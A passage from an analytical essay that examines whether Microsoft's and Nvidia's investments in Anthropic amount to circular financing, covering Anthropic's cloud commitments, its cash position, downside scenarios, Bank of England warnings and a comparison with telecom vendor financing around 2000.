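| Nvidia's $10 billion pledge | About $30 billion of Nvidia systems for one gigawatt | 33% |
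| Both pledges and both purchases at the listing, $26 billion | The latest Azure minimum, at least $47.2 billion | Up to 55% |

At the contract's average rate of $561 million a month, Microsoft's $5 billion would pay for about nine of its 80 months. Anthropic would have to find the other $39.9 billion elsewhere. By June 2026, Microsoft had probably paid only about half of its pledge, enough to cover less than 6% of the contract's minimum.

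The last row is the calculation most favourable to the critics. It assumes that both companies paid their pledges in full and that Anthropic spent every dollar from them on Azure. Even then, nearly half of the money would have to come from customers or other investors.

The $30 billion for Nvidia's systems is Huang's own estimate, and the money would reach Nvidia only indirectly, through Microsoft. But Nvidia has a strong incentive to invest, because its products are so profitable. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so its products cost about a quarter of their selling price to make. At that margin, $30 billion of systems would earn Nvidia about $22 billion before research and other overheads. Nvidia could lose its whole $10 billion investment and still make money overall, if it wouldn't have made those sales otherwise.

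That condition probably didn't hold in late 2025. Nvidia said cloud capacity was sold out, so other customers would likely have bought the same systems. The investment is easier to explain as a way to stop Anthropic from relying even more on Google's and Amazon's chips. Nvidia also doesn't need Anthropic to make its growth look good. Its revenue in that one quarter was $115.8 billion, nearly four times the estimated sales from a full gigawatt.

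Nvidia spent about $15.7 billion in total on other companies' shares in the same quarter. If all of that money had come back as orders, it would have made up about 14% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. This is a rough upper limit on how much revenue the quarter's share purchases could have financed, but it leaves out Nvidia's guarantees of other companies' debts.

### How the companies and analysts respond

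Huang defends Nvidia's investments by saying that they spread the use of its software and buy it a share of successful companies. Those may be good reasons to invest, but they don't refute the charge that Nvidia is financing its own sales, since wider use of its software leads to more chip sales. Nadella had openly described Microsoft and Anthropic as each other's customers, and Anthropic declined to comment beyond its announcement.

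In November 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia studies a customer's strength and plans closely before it helps finance a data centre, Osmonbekov reported. Such checks reduce the risk of backing a weak company, but Nvidia could still lose money if its own forecast of AI demand were wrong.

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson said Nvidia had also depended on OpenAI and was now helping to create broader demand, which is close to what the critics say. James Kisner of Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov that Nvidia has enough cash for its investments, but that a cynic could say it was "just generating their own demand". He thought Nvidia had good reason to continue because the stock market had rewarded the strategy.

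Baker sees "nothing wrong" with a large company investing in a promising customer, but he objects that a substantial part of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google comes from those two companies, directly or indirectly. The fundraising totals partly support this. Before the listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, of which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had provided at most about $56 billion, or 40%. After the listing, the suppliers' share fell to about 32%, even counting all seven companies in the private placement. Microsoft and Nvidia together account for only about 10%.

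### Whether Anthropic can pay

The charge was more persuasive when the companies announced the deal. Anthropic spent about $1.60 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of sales in 2025, so it couldn't have paid its suppliers without investors' money.

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers were paying enough to cover all its computing suppliers. Revenue was $16.96 billion and computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of sales, according to Sean. That left $7.1 billion for salaries and other costs.

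Some of those customers are also suppliers, but none accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in 2026. Anthropic would therefore still have more than enough revenue to pay its computing bill without any of Microsoft's purchases.

Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised by October 2026. In the first half of that year, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent, according to Mowshowitz. In effect, most of the money Microsoft and Nvidia invested was still unspent.

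This is the best evidence against a simple version of the charge, that the suppliers' cash goes straight back to them. But money can support sales without being spent. A cloud company will more readily reserve years of capacity for a customer with $131 billion than for one with $10 billion, so Anthropic might not have been able to sign such large contracts without its investors.

Anthropic's bills are about to rise, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, by Sean's count, and then received about $117 billion from the listing and the placement, which together would cover the coming year's bills more than three times.

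The later years are less secure. The Korean news report *앤트로픽, 현금 2,127억 달러 확보해도 2030년까지 컴퓨팅 대금 절반 못 채운다* (송, 2026) says that $212.7 billion in cash would cover less than half of Anthropic's computing bills until 2030. The figure seems to leave out the $26 billion placement, but even with it, Anthropic would still need a great deal of money from customers.

### If demand fell

Anthropic's customers can often cut their spending quickly, while its commitments to the three large clouds last until the 2030s. The table estimates Anthropic's cash after a bad year. It starts with about $249 billion, which is its September cash and investments plus the new money from the listing. It assumes that Anthropic pays the full $70.7 billion and another $21 billion in other costs. The $21 billion is estimated from the 11% adjusted operating margin that Mowshowitz cites for the third quarter.

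| Revenue over the year | Amount | Shortfall | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate | $68 billion | $24 billion | $225 billion |
| Falls by a quarter | $51 billion | $41 billion | $208 billion |
| Falls by half | $34 billion | $58 billion | $191 billion |

Anthropic could survive any one of these years. It could also reduce the shortfall by cancelling most of its SpaceX contract and spending less on sales and hiring. A slump lasting several years would be much more dangerous, because the bills grow as suppliers deliver more capacity.

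In a slump, Microsoft and Nvidia would first lose money on their Anthropic shares. If Anthropic's share price halved from $83, Microsoft would lose at least $4.5 billion on the 109 million shares it probably owns. Nvidia would lose between $5 billion and $21 billion, depending on how many shares it holds. Both could easily absorb this, since Nvidia alone made $65.3 billion in profit in the quarter to October. Nvidia's private holdings lost $1 billion in that quarter, according to Osmonbekov, but gains on its other shares more than offset the loss.

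The backlog would shrink more slowly. Weak demand for Claude doesn't cancel Anthropic's minimum commitment, so Microsoft would keep the contract in its backlog unless Anthropic couldn't pay or the two companies renegotiated. Extra orders, such as the $4.3 billion of capacity Anthropic added in November 2026, would disappear sooner. Losing the whole contract would reduce Microsoft's backlog by about 7%.

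Nvidia would keep the money from systems it had already sold, but cloud companies would order fewer new ones. Kisner calls Nvidia "double exposed" because its chip sales and the value of its investments would fall together. Microsoft's sales and investments are exposed in the same way, and the problem would probably extend beyond Anthropic. A general fall in demand for AI would also hurt OpenAI, which accounts for far more of Microsoft's backlog and investments.

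New financing would become scarcer just when Anthropic needed it. Google's remaining investment depends on Anthropic's revenue, and other suppliers would have less reason to invest in a customer that was ordering less.

### The Bank of England's warning

Regulators worry more about losses spreading between companies than about one company's accounts. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this was making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another.

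The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies had just over $4 trillion in debts and other commitments, such as leases and guarantees. It said these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The $4 trillion measures what the companies might have to pay and is not a forecast of losses. The Bank also judged that the UK financial system had remained resilient.

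According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), circular financing may make it hard for a lender to tell who would bear the loss if a data centre project failed. One company can finance the data centre, supply its equipment and buy its services, while a separate company set up for the project borrows the money.

The shares that Microsoft and Nvidia bought carry little of this risk. Both companies can afford them, and any loss would fall mainly on their own shareholders. Debt is more worrying, and Nvidia is increasingly involved in it. By October 2026, Nvidia had guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations, twice what it had spent on shares in the previous nine months.

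One such guarantee may involve Anthropic. The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* reports that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for Nscale, a young cloud company, to develop a 460-megawatt data centre that Anthropic plans to use. At Huang's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, the site would need about $14 billion of Nvidia systems. If Nscale defaulted, Nvidia might have to pay for part of a project that had bought Nvidia's systems.

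A guarantee can save the borrower a lot of interest. Fortune (2025) reported that start-ups building data centres had paid interest of up to 15%, compared with 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft. It also reported that Nvidia's backing helped OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave borrow at rates closer to the lower range. The analyst Jay Goldberg compared this backing to parents co-signing a mortgage. On a $10 billion loan, a cut from 15% to 8% saves $700 million a year.

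Lenders were becoming more cautious by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that some of CoreWeave's debt was trading at about 74 cents on the dollar, and that Citi and JPMorgan were reportedly trying to pass some of their AI loans to other investors.

Anthropic's relationships show how hard it is to trace money between companies. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships. The two companies named each other in only four. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, for example, but doesn't name it in the prospectus. These omissions may be legal, but an outsider reading only one company's filings would miss many connections.

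### The comparison with telecom companies around 2000

In the late 1990s, telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new phone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a wireless broadband company. Lucent's sales grew, but Winstar didn't earn enough to repay its debts and went bankrupt in 2001. A US appeals court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't need so that Lucent could report higher revenue.

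The Anthropic deal resembles this in that suppliers are funding a fast-growing customer, and all of them are building capacity for demand they expect in later years. But Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares instead of making loans, so Anthropic doesn't have to repay them and can't default on their investments in a bad year. Microsoft's pledge also covers only about a ninth of the Azure minimum, and Anthropic's customers already pay more than its computing costs.

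AI suppliers are worse off in one respect, because AI chips become outdated much faster than fibre-optic cable. Much of the cable that telecom companies laid around 2000 was still useful years later, when internet traffic caught up. If demand for AI arrived five years late, much of today's equipment would have lost most of its value.

Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom is the closest match to the old telecom loans. According to Zinner, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to help pay the rent, and also bought stock at the listing. If Anthropic borrows the money and then runs into trouble, Broadcom could lose rent, loan repayments and the value of its shares at the same time.
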